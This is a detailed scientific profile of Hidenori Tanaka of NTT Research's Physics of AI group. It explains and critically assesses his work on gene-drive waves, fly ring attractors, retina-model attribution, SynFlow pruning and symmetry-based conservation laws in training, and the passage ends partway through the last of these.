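# Hidenori Tanaka: from physics and neuroscience to leading NTT Research's physics of AI group

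## Training in physics and the path to NTT Research

Hidenori Tanaka is a physicist who studies how artificial intelligence systems learn. Tanaka leads the Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group (PAI Group) at NTT Research, the Silicon Valley research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, and directs a programme in the "physics of intelligence" at Harvard University's Center for Brain Science. Tanaka's papers published before 2018 were about superconductors, self-copying particles and the spread of engineered genes. Research on the fly brain then led Tanaka to AI.

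Tanaka now studies artificial neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came along, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. A computer sets the weights through training. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, repeating this over a great many examples. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and its engineers can write down every step of the arithmetic without knowing how the finished network does what it does. This kind of problem is familiar to physicists, since knowing the rule for how two molecules attract each other doesn't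 make it obvious when water will freeze.

### Kyoto and Harvard

Tanaka grew up in Tokyo. The CV on Tanaka's personal website lists a physics degree at Kyoto University from 2010 to 2014 and a doctorate in applied physics at Harvard from 2014 to 2018. The earliest paper it lists, from 2015, concerns vortices in the superconductor strontium ruthenate. Tanaka's advisers at Harvard were David Nelson, a theorist of disordered and soft materials, and Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician. With Brenner, Tanaka wrote about clusters of tiny particles that copy themselves and mutate, and about hot particles that attract one another in a cold fluid. NTT Research's profile of Tanaka gives the title of the 2018 dissertation as "Statistical Physics of Evolving Self-Replicators and Ring Neural Networks". These two subjects have no obvious connection, but two papers written with Nelson show how Tanaka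 came to work on both.

### A wave that can be stopped

The first, *Spatial gene drives and pushed genetic waves* by Tanaka, Stone and Nelson, appeared in PNAS in 2017. A gene drive is a stretch of engineered DNA that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half. When an embryo inherits one copy of the drive and one ordinary ("wild-type") copy of the gene, the CRISPR/Cas9 gene-editing machinery encoded by the drive converts the ordinary copy into a second copy of the drive. The drive can therefore spread through a population even though it harms the organisms that carry it. Biologists want to use such drives to make mosquitoes that cannot transmit malaria, but a few escaped insects might permanently change a wild species.

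Tanaka, Howard Stone and Nelson asked how a drive spreads across space, and whether anyone could stop it. Their model has one main parameter, the fitness cost *s*: an organism with the drive has 1 − *s* times the fitness of a wild one. They assumed that conversion always succeeds, so that every organism carries either two copies of the drive or none. If *q* is the drive's share of the gene pool and *p* = 1 − *q* is the wild-type share, then after one generation of random mating the two stand in the ratio

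*p*² : (1 − *s*)(*q*² + 2*pq*).

While the drive is rare, *q*² is negligible and the drive's share multiplies by about 2(1 − *s*) each generation. The 2 comes from conversion and the 1 − *s* from the harm. The product exceeds 1 only when *s* is below 0.5, so below that value a drive grows from any starting share, however small, unless chance eliminates it while only a few individuals carry it.

To put the organisms on a map, the three researchers added a term for random dispersal. With τ for the generation time and *D* for the rate of dispersal, the equation is

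τ ∂*q*/∂*t* = τ*D* ∂²*q*/∂*x*² + *s* *q*(1 − *q*)(*q* − *q**) / [1 − *s* *q*(2 − *q*)], where *q** = (2*s* − 1)/*s*.

The first term on the right smooths out differences between neighbouring places. The second gives local growth or decline, depending on whether *q* is above or below the threshold *q**. When *s* is below 0.5, *q** is negative, so there is no threshold. The drive then travels as a *pulled* wave, in which the few carriers at the leading edge multiply on their own and pull the rest of the wave along. Ronald Fisher and, independently, Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov described such waves in the 1930s. They are very hard to stop, because any carriers that get past an obstacle can restart the wave on the other side.

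Above 0.5, the threshold exists. The sparse carriers at the leading edge would decline if left alone, so the wave is a *pushed* wave, which advances only because the dense population behind them keeps spreading forward.

The upper limit of 0.697 is harder to derive, and Tanaka and colleagues used an approach from physics to find it. They rewrote the growth term as the slope of an energy landscape, with valleys at *q* = 0 (no drive) and *q* = 1 (drive everywhere) and a hill between them at *q**. The boundary between the two states moves so that the state with the deeper valley spreads. As *s* rises, the valley at *q* = 1 gets shallower, until at *s* ≈ 0.697 the two are equally deep and the wave stops. Above that value, the wave reverses and the drive dies out. Dropping the denominator from the growth term, a common simplification, would put the limit at two thirds. The upper limit exists only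 because the population is spread out in space. In a single well-mixed population, a drive with *s* = 0.8 could still take over if it started above its threshold of 75 per cent.

The same mathematics describes the freezing of supercooled water, where an ice crystal grows only if it starts out larger than a critical size. A pushed gene drive likewise needs a critical nucleus of enough carriers over a wide enough area, which population geneticists call a critical propagule. In one pair of simulations, *s* was 0.58 and the drive made up half the gene pool at the centre of the release, well above the threshold of about 28 per cent. A release 3 units wide, measured in the natural length scale √(τ*D*), died out, while one 6 units wide spread everywhere. A few escaped mosquitoes would fall far short of a critical nucleus, which is the main safety argument for the pushed regime.

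It also makes barriers possible. Suppose the drive makes its carriers vulnerable to an insecticide that doesn't harm wild mosquitoes, and someone sprays a strip of land with it. In the simulations, some carriers always diffused across the strip. They restarted the wave when *s* = 0.479, but when *s* = 0.542 there were too few of them to form a nucleus, so the wave ended at the strip. In two dimensions, even a strip with a gap 6 units wide held back a pushed wave with *s* = 0.62, while a pulled wave with *s* = 0.48 leaked through.

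Tanaka and colleagues call drives that reduce their carriers' fitness by between 50 and about 70 per cent "socially responsible", but admit that this range is "rather narrow". An engineer would have to build a drive within it and keep it there while the organism goes on mutating. Imperfect conversion narrows the range further, although efficiencies reported by then were already 97 per cent in fruit flies and above 99.5 per cent in yeast. The model also leaves out chance fluctuations in small populations. The work is purely theoretical, and they recommend laboratory tests with microbes such as yeast before any field trials. They took their method from the population geneticist Nick Barton, who had used it to study zones where two varieties interbreed, and their contribution was to see that a question about biosafety depended on the shape of one curve.

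### From disordered solids to a fly's compass

Tanaka's second paper with Nelson, *Non-Hermitian Quasi-Localization and Ring Attractor Neural Networks* (2018), marked a move from physics into neuroscience. It started from a theory of electrons in impure solids. In a perfect crystal, an electron's wave spreads through the whole material, so the material conducts electricity. In the 1950s, the physicist Philip Anderson found that disorder can trap the wave, an effect now called Anderson localization. In one or two dimensions, even slight disorder confines essentially every wave to a small region, outside which it fades exponentially, and a conductor becomes an insulator. Physicists have since found the same effect in light, cold atoms and networks of springs.

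Neuroscientists had recently shown that a fruit fly's compass, the set of neurons that track its heading, forms a physical ring in the middle of its brain. At any moment one patch of the ring is active, and the position of this "bump" of activity corresponds to the direction the fly is facing. Theorists had proposed such circuits, called ring attractors, decades earlier. In the version that best fitted the fly data, each neuron excites its near neighbours, and every neuron inhibits all the others equally. The local excitation sustains the bump, and the global inhibition ensures that there is only one.

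Both problems come down to a matrix, a square table of numbers. In the solid the table records how easily an electron hops from one atom to another. In the brain the entry *J*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and the firing rate *r*ᵢ of each neuron follows

τ d*r*ᵢ/d*t* = −*r*ᵢ + *f*(Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ + *h*ᵢ),

where τ is now the neuron's reaction time, *h*ᵢ is input from outside the ring and *f* is a simple function. A weighted sum passed through a simple function is also what a unit in an artificial network computes. Every such matrix has eigenvectors, patterns of activity that keep their shape as they grow or shrink, each at its own rate. From a quiet start, the fastest-growing patterns soon dominate. ("Non-Hermitian" in the title refers to the fact that the connection from one neuron to another may differ in strength from the connection back, which the standard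 quantum theory does not allow.)

If all the connections of each kind are identical, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines that stretch around the whole ring. Tanaka and Nelson then let the strength of the excitatory connections vary at random by up to 25 per cent either way, as one might expect in living tissue. Without inhibition, the eigenvectors localized, as Anderson's theory predicts. Localization normally requires a matrix of mostly zeros, and global inhibition connects every neuron to every other. Yet when they restored the inhibition, the leading eigenvectors stayed nearly as concentrated, an effect they named quasi-localization. In one example, the eigenvector's magnitude fell by a factor of more than a thousand within about ten neurons of its peak.

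From this they predicted where the bump will settle when the fly has no cue. In a simulated ring of 200 neurons that started from uniform activity, several bumps grew at the peaks of the leading eigenvectors, then suppressed one another through inhibition until one remained. Across 500 random versions of the network, the remaining bump was near the peak of the top eigenvector 87 per cent of the time. This fell to 5 per cent when the inhibitory connections varied at random as strongly as the excitatory ones.

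In a second set of simulations, Tanaka and Nelson gave the network a weak, broad stimulus, 40 neurons wide, and moved its centre around the ring. The bump slid from where the stimulus put it to one of seven fixed places, which they described as "like a roulette wheel with irregular locations". Tanaka and Nelson suggest that a brain could use such places as a long-term memory for particular directions, one that noise would not easily disturb.

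The idea is clever, but the evidence for it is entirely computational. For it to apply to real flies, their inhibition would have to be much more uniform than their excitation, because the result fails otherwise. The pinning would also have to be useful to the animal. Being able to hold only seven headings seems more like a defect in the compass than a form of memory, unless the brain can control where those headings lie, and Tanaka and Nelson leave open how a brain might learn to do that. Still, the paper made a specific claim about a specific circuit, whereas much earlier work on random matrices in neuroscience had treated the brain's wiring as entirely random, with no spatial structure.

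### Stanford, NTT and the return to Harvard

By the time the ring paper came out, Tanaka had moved to Stanford University for a Masason postdoctoral fellowship, held from 2018 to 2019, with Surya Ganguli, who works on the theory of biological and artificial networks, and Daniel Fisher, a theoretical physicist. The fellowship led to a 2019 paper on the retina, the first in which Tanaka analyzed a trained artificial network to find out how it worked.

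NTT Research's *Research Opens New Neural Network Model Pathway to Understanding the Brain* (2020) dates Tanaka's arrival at the company to December 2019, when the company was five months old. Tanaka's CV gives 2020, presumably the first full year. Tanaka joined the Physics and Informatics Laboratories (PHI Lab), which worked mostly on computers that use light or quantum effects, and came to lead a small team there, the Intelligent Systems Group.

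That team soon had closer ties to Harvard than to California. In the autumn of 2021, NTT Research and Harvard's Center for Brain Science began a joint project on how animals keep their behaviour flexible as they navigate, a subject related to the fly's compass. Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Collaboration with NTT Research to advance computational neurobiology* (2022) gives the project's length as five years, so it was due to end in the autumn of 2026. In March 2022 the group moved into the Center, and Tanaka became an associate there while remaining an NTT employee.

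In April 2024 the NTT Research Foundation, a charity, endowed a wider programme of fellowships in the "physics of intelligence" at the Center. NTT Research (2024) described a two-year gift, renewable for up to three more years, that would total over $1.7 million only if renewed. Chae, Djerdjerian and Fields, in *Harvard Center for Brain Science Receives Up to $1.7 Million Gift*, a report for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, put it at more than $300,000 a year, so the firm commitment was more than $600,000. The fund can support two postdoctoral researchers, and Harvard controls how it is spent. Venkatesh Murthy, the Center's director, acknowledged to the *Crimson* how unformed the field was, asking, "How do you explain intelligent behavior in equations or in physics terms?"

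A year later the group left the PHI Lab. On 10 April 2025 NTT Research (2025) announced the Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group as an independent unit headed by Tanaka. The core team consisted of Tanaka, the scientist Maya Okawa and the postdoctoral fellow Ekdeep Singh Lubana. Okawa and Lubana had worked with Tanaka at Harvard. In October 2025 NTT Research added Mai Uchida, a child psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital, to study how AI systems affect their users' mental health.

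NTT Research's *PAI Lab* page gives Tanaka's title as "Scientist, PAI Lab" and names no head. The laboratory director NTT appointed in 2026 was for a different unit, the PHI Lab, where Tetsuomi Sogawa succeeded the retiring Yoshihisa Yamamoto on 1 May (NTT Research, 2026). Two months later, NTT Research's *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026) still called Tanaka Group Leader of the PAI Group and director of the Harvard programme, whose first two years of funding had by then run out. Earlier announcements had called the unit a "Group", but the change to "Lab" probably means little, since the 2026 announcement about Tanaka's unit uses both names.

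The team's membership has changed more than its leadership. In the July announcement of papers for that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning, Okawa is listed under both NTT and Harvard. Lubana is listed under NTT and Harvard on one paper but only under Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, on another. Eric Bigelow, a psychologist who had worked with the group for several years, is listed under both Goodfire and NTT. Researchers often keep the affiliation they held when they did the work, so these listings suggest that Lubana has left for Goodfire and that the collaboration has continued after the move.

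## The 2019 retina paper: finding mechanisms inside a network

By the late 2010s, trained neural networks were the most accurate models neuroscientists had of several visual areas of the brain, but it was less clear what anyone had learned from them. Scientists fully understand neither the brain circuit nor the trained network, so modelling one with the other may give good predictions but no explanation. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) tried to get an explanation out of such a network in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*. They chose the retina because physiologists already knew enough about its wiring to recognise a wrong answer. The paper came out of Tanaka's Stanford fellowship and appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2019.

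In addition to good predictions, the group wanted a model whose internal steps match those of the real circuit, that lets a person see how it produces a response, and that suggests new experiments.

### The network and the four effects

Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells. The fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. ON bipolar cells respond to brightening and OFF bipolar cells to darkening. Amacrine cells, most of which are inhibitory, adjust the signals on their way to the ganglion cells.

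Tanaka's colleagues in the Stanford laboratories of Surya Ganguli and the neurobiologist Stephen Baccus had already built the network and trained it to predict how salamander ganglion cells fire in response to films of natural scenes. Its input is the last 0.4 seconds of film, as a grid of 50 × 50 pixels at 40 time steps. The first layer has eight filters, each a template of weights covering a patch of the image over a stretch of time. The network applies every filter at 36 × 36 positions, which makes 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 units, and the eight filters stand for eight types of cell. A second layer combines their outputs, and a third adds up the results to give each ganglion cell's firing rate. Between layers the network replaces negative values with zero, because otherwise the three layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

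The network's predictions were nearly as accurate as the natural variability of the cells allowed. It also reproduced the results of classic experiments with simple artificial stimuli, even though its training data included none of these stimuli. Tanaka and colleagues picked four of these results.

The omitted stimulus response is the most puzzling. A regular train of flashes makes a ganglion cell fire after each flash. If the experimenter leaves a flash out, the cell fires a larger burst at about the time its next response was due. For trains of 6 to 12 flashes a second, the delay between the last flash and the burst grows in step with the interval between flashes, so the retina must briefly keep some trace of the rhythm.

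In latency coding, a stronger change in light makes a cell fire sooner. In motion reversal, a moving bar suddenly turns back, and cells near the turning point fire a sharp burst at a fixed delay after the turn, regardless of the bar's exact position when it turned. In motion anticipation, the wave of activity that a moving bar causes across the retina is further forward than the retina's processing time would suggest. Theorists had models for each effect, but no other single model accounted for both natural scenes and all four effects.

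### From 10,368 units to a few

The group's first step was to work out how much each unit contributed to a response. They used integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan had published in 2017 for explaining the outputs of image classifiers. Write the firing rate as *r* = *F*(*s*), where *s* is the list of all the pixel values in the recent film. The traditional approach in neuroscience measures the slope of *F* for each pixel near a blank grey screen and assumes that the slope stays the same for stronger stimuli. In a nonlinear system it doesn't. Integrated gradients start from the blank screen, *s* = 0, turn up the contrast gradually until the real stimulus is reached, and average the slope along the way. The attribution of pixel *i* is

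*A*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*s*ᵢ) dα, with the slope taken at the point α*s*.

As long as the blank screen produces no response, the attributions add up to exactly *F*(*s*).

A made-up cell with two inputs shows the difference. Its response is *F* = *s*₁² − *s*₁*s*₂, so the stimulus (3, 1) produces a response of 9 − 3 = 6. The slopes with respect to the two inputs are 2*s*₁ − *s*₂ and −*s*₁. At the point (3α, α) on the path they equal 5α and −3α, and their averages as α goes from 0 to 1 are 2.5 and −1.5. Multiplying these by the inputs, 3 and 1, gives attributions of 7.5 and −1.5, which add up to 6, so the first input raises the response and the second lowers it. Both slopes are 0 at zero input, so a linear expansion there would predict no response.

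Tanaka and colleagues were more interested in the network's internal units than in pixels. By the chain rule, the same integral splits the response among the first-layer units, giving each unit an attribution *A* = *G* × *u*. The term *u* is the output of the unit's filter, and *G* is an "effective weight", the average sensitivity of the firing rate to that unit along the path. Unlike an ordinary weight, *G* depends on the stimulus.

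This still left 10,368 numbers, and the second step was to look for a symmetry in the stimulus. A flash that fills the screen looks the same everywhere, so all 1,296 copies of a filter have the same output, and adding up their effective weights leaves one number for each of the 8 filters. A vertical bar moving sideways looks the same at every height, so only the horizontal position matters, which leaves 8 × 36 = 288 numbers. Natural films have no such symmetry, so for them the group could only suggest statistical compression as future work.

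The last step, model reduction, was to keep the few units with the largest attributions and connect them to the ganglion cell through their effective weights. Tanaka returned to model reduction a year later in work on pruning.

### What the small models contained

Theorists had offered two main explanations of the omitted stimulus response. Juan Gao and colleagues proposed in 2009 that bipolar cells oscillate and adjust their rhythm to the flashes, but later recordings from bipolar cells showed no such adjustment. A 2008 model by Birgit Werner and colleagues combined one ON and one OFF pathway. In the model, the start of the burst shifted with the flash interval but the peak did not, whereas in the retina the peak comes when the missing response was due.

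The reduction left three of the eight filter types, one OFF and two ON. The OFF type produces the small responses to the individual flashes, and the two ON types produce the burst. One ON filter peaks early and has a long tail, so it adds up several recent flashes and contributes more when they come faster. The other peaks later and has a short tail, so it responds only to the last flash, by the same amount at every flash rate.

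The burst is therefore the sum of an early bump and a late one. After a fast train, the early bump is strong and makes the burst peak earlier, while after a slow train mostly the late bump remains, so the peak comes later. Nothing in this circuit oscillates or measures an interval. Tanaka and colleagues proposed, as a new hypothesis for physiologists to test, that the response depends on three bipolar pathways with different timing.

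For the other effects, the reduction arrived at explanations that others had already proposed. Latency coding needs a fast OFF pathway that excites the ganglion cell and a slower ON pathway that inhibits it. When the light drops further, the delayed inhibition strengthens and cuts off the later part of the response, so the peak moves earlier. In motion anticipation, a moving bar begins to excite a cell before reaching the centre of the cell's field of view, and direction-dependent inhibition trims the trailing edge of the wave of activity.

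Motion reversal is more complicated. The OFF filter's outputs at different positions largely cancel out at the moment of the burst, so no fixed weighted sum of them could produce it. In the network, the effective weights of these units rapidly change sign after the bar turns, so the outputs no longer cancel. This explains the burst but not its fixed delay, because the burst should come later when the bar turns further away. An ON filter keeps the delay fixed by supplying inhibition that grows with the distance and cuts off the late part of the burst. The same OFF and ON filters account for all three effects, and the omitted stimulus response needs only one more ON filter.

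### How strong was the evidence?

Tanaka and colleagues announced three "experimentally verified mechanisms" on their conference poster. The experiments were old, and most of them had inspired the earlier models. Recovering known mechanisms from a network that nobody had designed to contain them is an achievement, and a method that failed this check would be worthless. But it isn't a new test of the retina, and people who already know the answer have some freedom in deciding which units are important.

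The standard of success was also loose. The group kept the smallest set of units that captured the "defining features" of each effect, and described two of the matches with earlier theories as "qualitatively consistent". Neither the paper nor its supplement measures how much of the full network's response a reduced model reproduces. The account of motion reversal is also incomplete. Nonlinear steps later in the network make the weights change sign, but the reduced circuit takes those weights as given.

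A subtler difficulty is that the attributions depend on the baseline. Suppose the path for the two-input cell starts from (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). The response there is also 0, so the attributions must still add up to 6, but the second input no longer changes along the path. Its attribution is therefore 0, and the first input gets all 6. An input that held the response back now appears irrelevant, though neither the cell nor the stimulus has changed. In the supplement, Tanaka and colleagues analyse the omitted stimulus response from two baselines, a blank screen and an uninterrupted train of flashes. With the second baseline, the attribution concentrates on the first missing flash. They rightly treat the two results as answers to different questions, but this means that units are important only relative to the baseline the researcher chooses, even if a grey screen is a natural choice for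 the retina.

The reviewers were divided too. In its published decision, NeurIPS (2019) called the discussion extensive and controversial, and asked the group to revise the exposition significantly and state more clearly what was new.

### The follow-up in *Neuron*

*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account four years later, combining the network, the recordings behind it and the attribution method. It has four equal first authors, including Tanaka, who designed and carried out the integrated-gradients analyses. Tanaka's website describes the role as "theoretical co-first author". NTT Research lists a preprint by the same eleven people from 17 December 2019, three days after the NeurIPS meeting ended, so the 2023 paper was not an independent check on the 2019 one.

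The 2019 paper added evidence that the network resembles a retina internally. The group compared the network's internal units with recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other salamander retinas. The best-matching unit was about as similar to a recorded cell as the best match among the other recorded cells, although the group had not fitted the network to any of them. The training films were also a harder test than ordinary films would have been. They were photographs that changed every second and jittered to imitate small eye movements, with no regular flashes or separately moving objects. One further effect, sensitivity to an object that moves differently from its background, appeared only after the group retrained the network on films of swimming fish.

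The follow-up also added some of the missing evidence for the explanation of the omitted stimulus response. The delay of the burst increased with the flash interval across the network's ganglion cells, with a slope close to one, as in real retinas. The group built a three-pathway model, compared it with the full network, and found that it was enough to reproduce the main features of the response. A network trained on random flicker lacked one of the three pathways and showed no omitted stimulus response.

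But the three pathways had changed by 2023. In 2019 they were one OFF and two ON, and the two ON types caused the burst. The 2023 version had two OFF and one ON, and the burst came from the ON type together with one of the OFF types. Only the more abstract idea remained, that the ratio between two contributions with different timing sets the delay. The change matters because the hypothesis was meant to help physiologists choose which cells to look at. In 2019 Tanaka and colleagues had suggested checking whether networks with different starting weights, designs or training data all reduce to the same small circuit, and on this evidence they do so only roughly.

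The explanation of latency coding changed as well. Tanaka and colleagues had described the pairing of fast OFF excitation with slow ON inhibition as "consistent with all existing experimental facts". Maheswaranathan and colleagues found excitation and inhibition in both the ON and the OFF pathways. They pointed out that in a 2008 experiment, OFF pathways still showed latency coding after drugs had blocked the ON pathway, which fits the new explanation better. The 2019 analysis had matched an earlier theory, and both needed correcting, which illustrates why agreement with earlier theories is weak evidence.

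### Experiments on the missing flash

*Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells* (Ebert, Buffet and colleagues, 2024), from a French group, is the most direct test so far of the omitted stimulus hypothesis. The group recorded from mouse retinas during trains of 12 dark flashes, at 6 to 16 flashes a second. Of the 143 ON ganglion cells that responded after the train stopped, 40 shifted the timing of their response with the interval between flashes. The group then added strychnine, which blocks the inhibitory transmitter glycine and so silences the output of one class of amacrine cells. The 12 cells they analysed still fired a burst after the flashes stopped, but its timing no longer followed the rhythm, and the slope of response delay against flash interval fell from 1.13 to 0.07.

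They attribute the timing to a synapse that weakens with use. In their circuit model, the burst is a rebound when the dark flashes end. The flashes excite an OFF amacrine cell, which delays the burst through inhibition. Fast flashes deplete the cell's supply of transmitter, so the inhibition weakens by about 30 per cent and the burst comes early. Slow flashes deplete it by only about 10 per cent, so the burst comes late. Holding the synapse's strength constant in the model reduced the slope to 0.31.

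Ebert and colleagues present this as a rival to the 2019 hypothesis, writing that a "purely excitatory mechanism" does not fit their findings. They are probably right about the biology, because blocking glycine should not have abolished the shift if two sets of bipolar cells were enough to set the timing. Their findings conflict less with the network itself. A positive attribution there means only that a unit raises the final firing rate, by whatever route, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already warned that the network's layers need not correspond one-to-one to bipolar and amacrine cells. Ebert and colleagues themselves suspect that the pathways Tanaka's group isolated are mixtures of the two. The 2019 hypothesis seems mistaken in equating filter types with bipolar cells.

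The network's short memory is another problem. In *Encoding surprise by retinal ganglion cells*, Despotović, Joffrois and colleagues (2024) showed random sequences of flashes to the retina of an axolotl, a kind of salamander. The omitted stimulus response grew steadily with the number of flashes before the gap, up to 11 in one example. The flashes came every 120 milliseconds, and the response peaked about 240 milliseconds after the start of the last one. By then, a network whose input covers 400 milliseconds receives only the last two or three flashes, so its response would be the same after 4 flashes as after 11. The retina must therefore use a slower process, and a synapse that weakens with repeated use is a good candidate. Ebert and colleagues found a related effect in mice, where the slope was 0.84 after 12 flashes and 0.69 after 5, although the differences in delay at individual flash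 rates were not statistically significant after correction.

Their own account is far from proven. They could not stop the synapse from tiring without also changing its strength, so the central claim depends on a model with 19 parameters, some of which they set by hand to give the right slope. Strychnine also acts on the whole retina. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of amacrine cells, accepts that glycine is critical for the shift in timing but notes that the specific cells have not been identified.

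Other mechanisms can also produce the effect. Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, trained a network of spiking units to predict natural films about an eighth of a second ahead, without fitting it to any retina. About 16 per cent of its units showed an omitted stimulus response, and the timing of the response across the units shifted with the flash interval. The response came mainly from a filter with a positive and a negative phase, combined with the way the units build up charge before they fire. Removing the connections between units, which partly represent amacrine cells, made little difference except at the slowest flash rate.

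So at least three circuits can produce a burst whose timing follows the rhythm of the flashes, and building a fourth would not settle which one the retina uses. The strychnine experiment is stronger evidence because it changed a real retina, but that retina was a mouse's, and the 2019 network modeled a salamander's. In 2008 Greg Schwartz and Michael Berry blocked amacrine inhibition in salamanders and found that the omitted stimulus response persisted, but they did not check whether its timing still followed the rhythm. Repeating their experiment at several flash rates would be the fairest test of Tanaka's hypothesis.

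## Research at NTT: conserved quantities and controlled experiments

In the retina study, Tanaka and colleagues cut a large trained network down to a handful of units. Tanaka then asked whether a network can be cut down before it has learned anything, and answered the question in a 2020 paper with Daniel Kunin of Stanford. That paper and two of their later ones each rely on a conserved quantity. From 2023, Tanaka's group turned to experiments on small networks and synthetic data, and other people led much of that work.

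### Pruning a network before training

Engineers usually prune a network after training it, which reduces the computation needed to run it but not to train it. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin showed that a network whose weights are still random contains much smaller networks that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone. But to find one, they had to train and prune repeatedly, which took far more computation than training the full network once. Two methods that need less computation, SNIP and GraSP, run a sample of the training data through the untrained network, score every weight using the slope of the loss, and delete the lowest-scoring weights all at once.

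Both methods fail abruptly if they delete too many weights. In this failure, called layer collapse, they remove every weight in one layer even though they could have removed weights elsewhere, and no signal can then cross the network. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues, 2020) explains why this happens and introduces SynFlow, a method that avoids it. Tanaka and Kunin contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Daniel Yamins and Surya Ganguli.

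Their explanation covers any score of the form

*S*(*w*) = *w* × ∂*R*/∂*w*,

where *w* is a weight and *R* is a single number that depends on the network's output. This is close to the attributions in the retina paper, with weights in place of internal units. Tanaka and colleagues proved that the scores on the connections into a hidden unit add up to the same total as the scores on the connections out of it, much as the current flowing into an electrical junction equals the current flowing out. The proof works for the common type of unit that replaces negative values with zero. Leaving aside the constant terms that some units add, it follows that every layer has the same total score.

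SynFlow computes *R* by making all the weights positive, feeding a 1 into every input and adding up the outputs. For example, a network with one input, two hidden units and one output might have weights of 2 and 1 into the hidden units and weights of 3 and 1 out of them. Then *R* = 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

| Weight | Slope of *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (into the first hidden unit) | 3 | 6 |
| 1 (into the second) | 1 | 1 |
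| 3 (out of the first) | 2 | 6 |
| 1 (out of the second) | 1 | 1 |

The scores in each layer add up to 7. Suppose a bigger network has one layer with 10 weights and another with 1,000, and the scores in each layer also total 7. The average scores are then 0.7 and 0.007, so if a method ranks all the weights together and removes the lowest-scoring ones in a single step, nearly all the weights it removes will come from the larger layer.

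The remedy is to remove a few weights at a time and recalculate the scores after each round. As the large layer shrinks, its total score is divided among fewer weights, so their scores rise. The scores in each layer of the small network total 7, so a round that removes less than that can't delete a whole layer. Removing the two weights that score 1 leaves a single path from input to output, which is the smallest network that still works. This argument requires positive scores, because large positive and negative scores could otherwise cancel out within a layer.

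These steps require no training examples because the input of ones replaces the data. SynFlow makes 100 passes through the network for any task, while SNIP and GraSP make 10,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Tanaka and colleagues compared SynFlow with SNIP, GraSP, random deletion and deletion of the smallest weights. They tested 12 combinations of four image-recognition networks and three image datasets, with three runs of each. The share of weights they kept ranged from all to one in 10,000. When fewer than about one weight in 32 remained, SynFlow was consistently the most accurate. With more weights left, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better. The researchers disclose in the appendix that a bug in the code tripled the learning rate, but it did so in every run of all five methods.

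Later in 2020 Frankle, Carbin and two co-authors tested the same family of methods and found that all of them gave less accurate networks than pruning after training. Shuffling SynFlow's choices within each layer, or replacing the surviving weights with new random ones, had little effect on accuracy. SynFlow's score seems to matter mainly for how many weights each layer keeps, rather than which ones.

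In a revised version of their paper, Tanaka and colleagues accepted these findings for convolutional networks at low compression, but denied that they undermined the theory, which was only about avoiding collapse. They pointed out that reversing the scores to delete the most important weights first immediately ruined SynFlow's results but made no noticeable difference to GraSP's. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Avoiding collapse keeps a network trainable but doesn't make it accurate, and pruning at initialization has not replaced pruning after training, which can use the information in the trained weights.

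The physics in SynFlow is modest. The proof needs only the chain rule, and other researchers had already noticed similar conservation properties. Tanaka and Kunin's contribution was to use a conserved total to explain an engineering failure and turn that explanation into a design rule.

### Symmetries that training breaks

Many networks include batch normalization, a step that rescales each unit's total to a standard average and spread. Doubling all the weights into such a unit therefore leaves its output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the scores on those weights add up to zero, and this law replaces SynFlow's conservation law. SynFlow avoids the problem by switching normalization off while it calculates scores. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) built a theory of training on symmetries of this kind. Kunin and Tanaka again contributed equally.

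In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a mechanical system has a corresponding conserved quantity. For instance, momentum is conserved if the laws of motion are the same everywhere. Kunin and colleagues found a counterpart to this theorem in gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the weights *w* change in infinitely small steps that reduce the loss. Gradient flow follows the equation d*w*/d*t* = −*g*, where *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to *w*.

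In a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, an input of *x* gives *w*₁*w*₂*x*, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. Doubling *w*₁ and halving *w*₂ leaves the output unchanged, as does any other change that preserves their product. The loss is therefore constant along such changes, so *w*₁*g*₁ = *w*₂*g*₂, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the loss with respect to each weight. Under gradient flow, *w*₁² changes at the rate −2*w*₁*g*₁ and *w*₂² at the rate −2*w*₂*g*₂. These rates are equal, so *w*₁² − *w*₂² stays constant.

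Suppose the weights start at 2 and 1, and the input and desired output are both 1. Any two weights whose product is 1 would solve the task, so there are infinitely many solutions. Gradient flow keeps the difference of the squared weights at its starting value of 3, so the starting weights determine which solution it reaches, in this case about 1.82 and 0.55.

Real training takes finite steps. If the loss is half the squared error, the slopes at the start are 1 and 2, and a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 1.9 and 0.8. This lowers the difference of their squares from 3 to 2.97. Each step of size η changes the difference by η²(*g*₁² − *g*₂²), and these changes add up over thousands of steps. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step, also breaks the law. On its own, it makes the difference fall exponentially, as e^(−2λ*t*), where λ is the decay rate.

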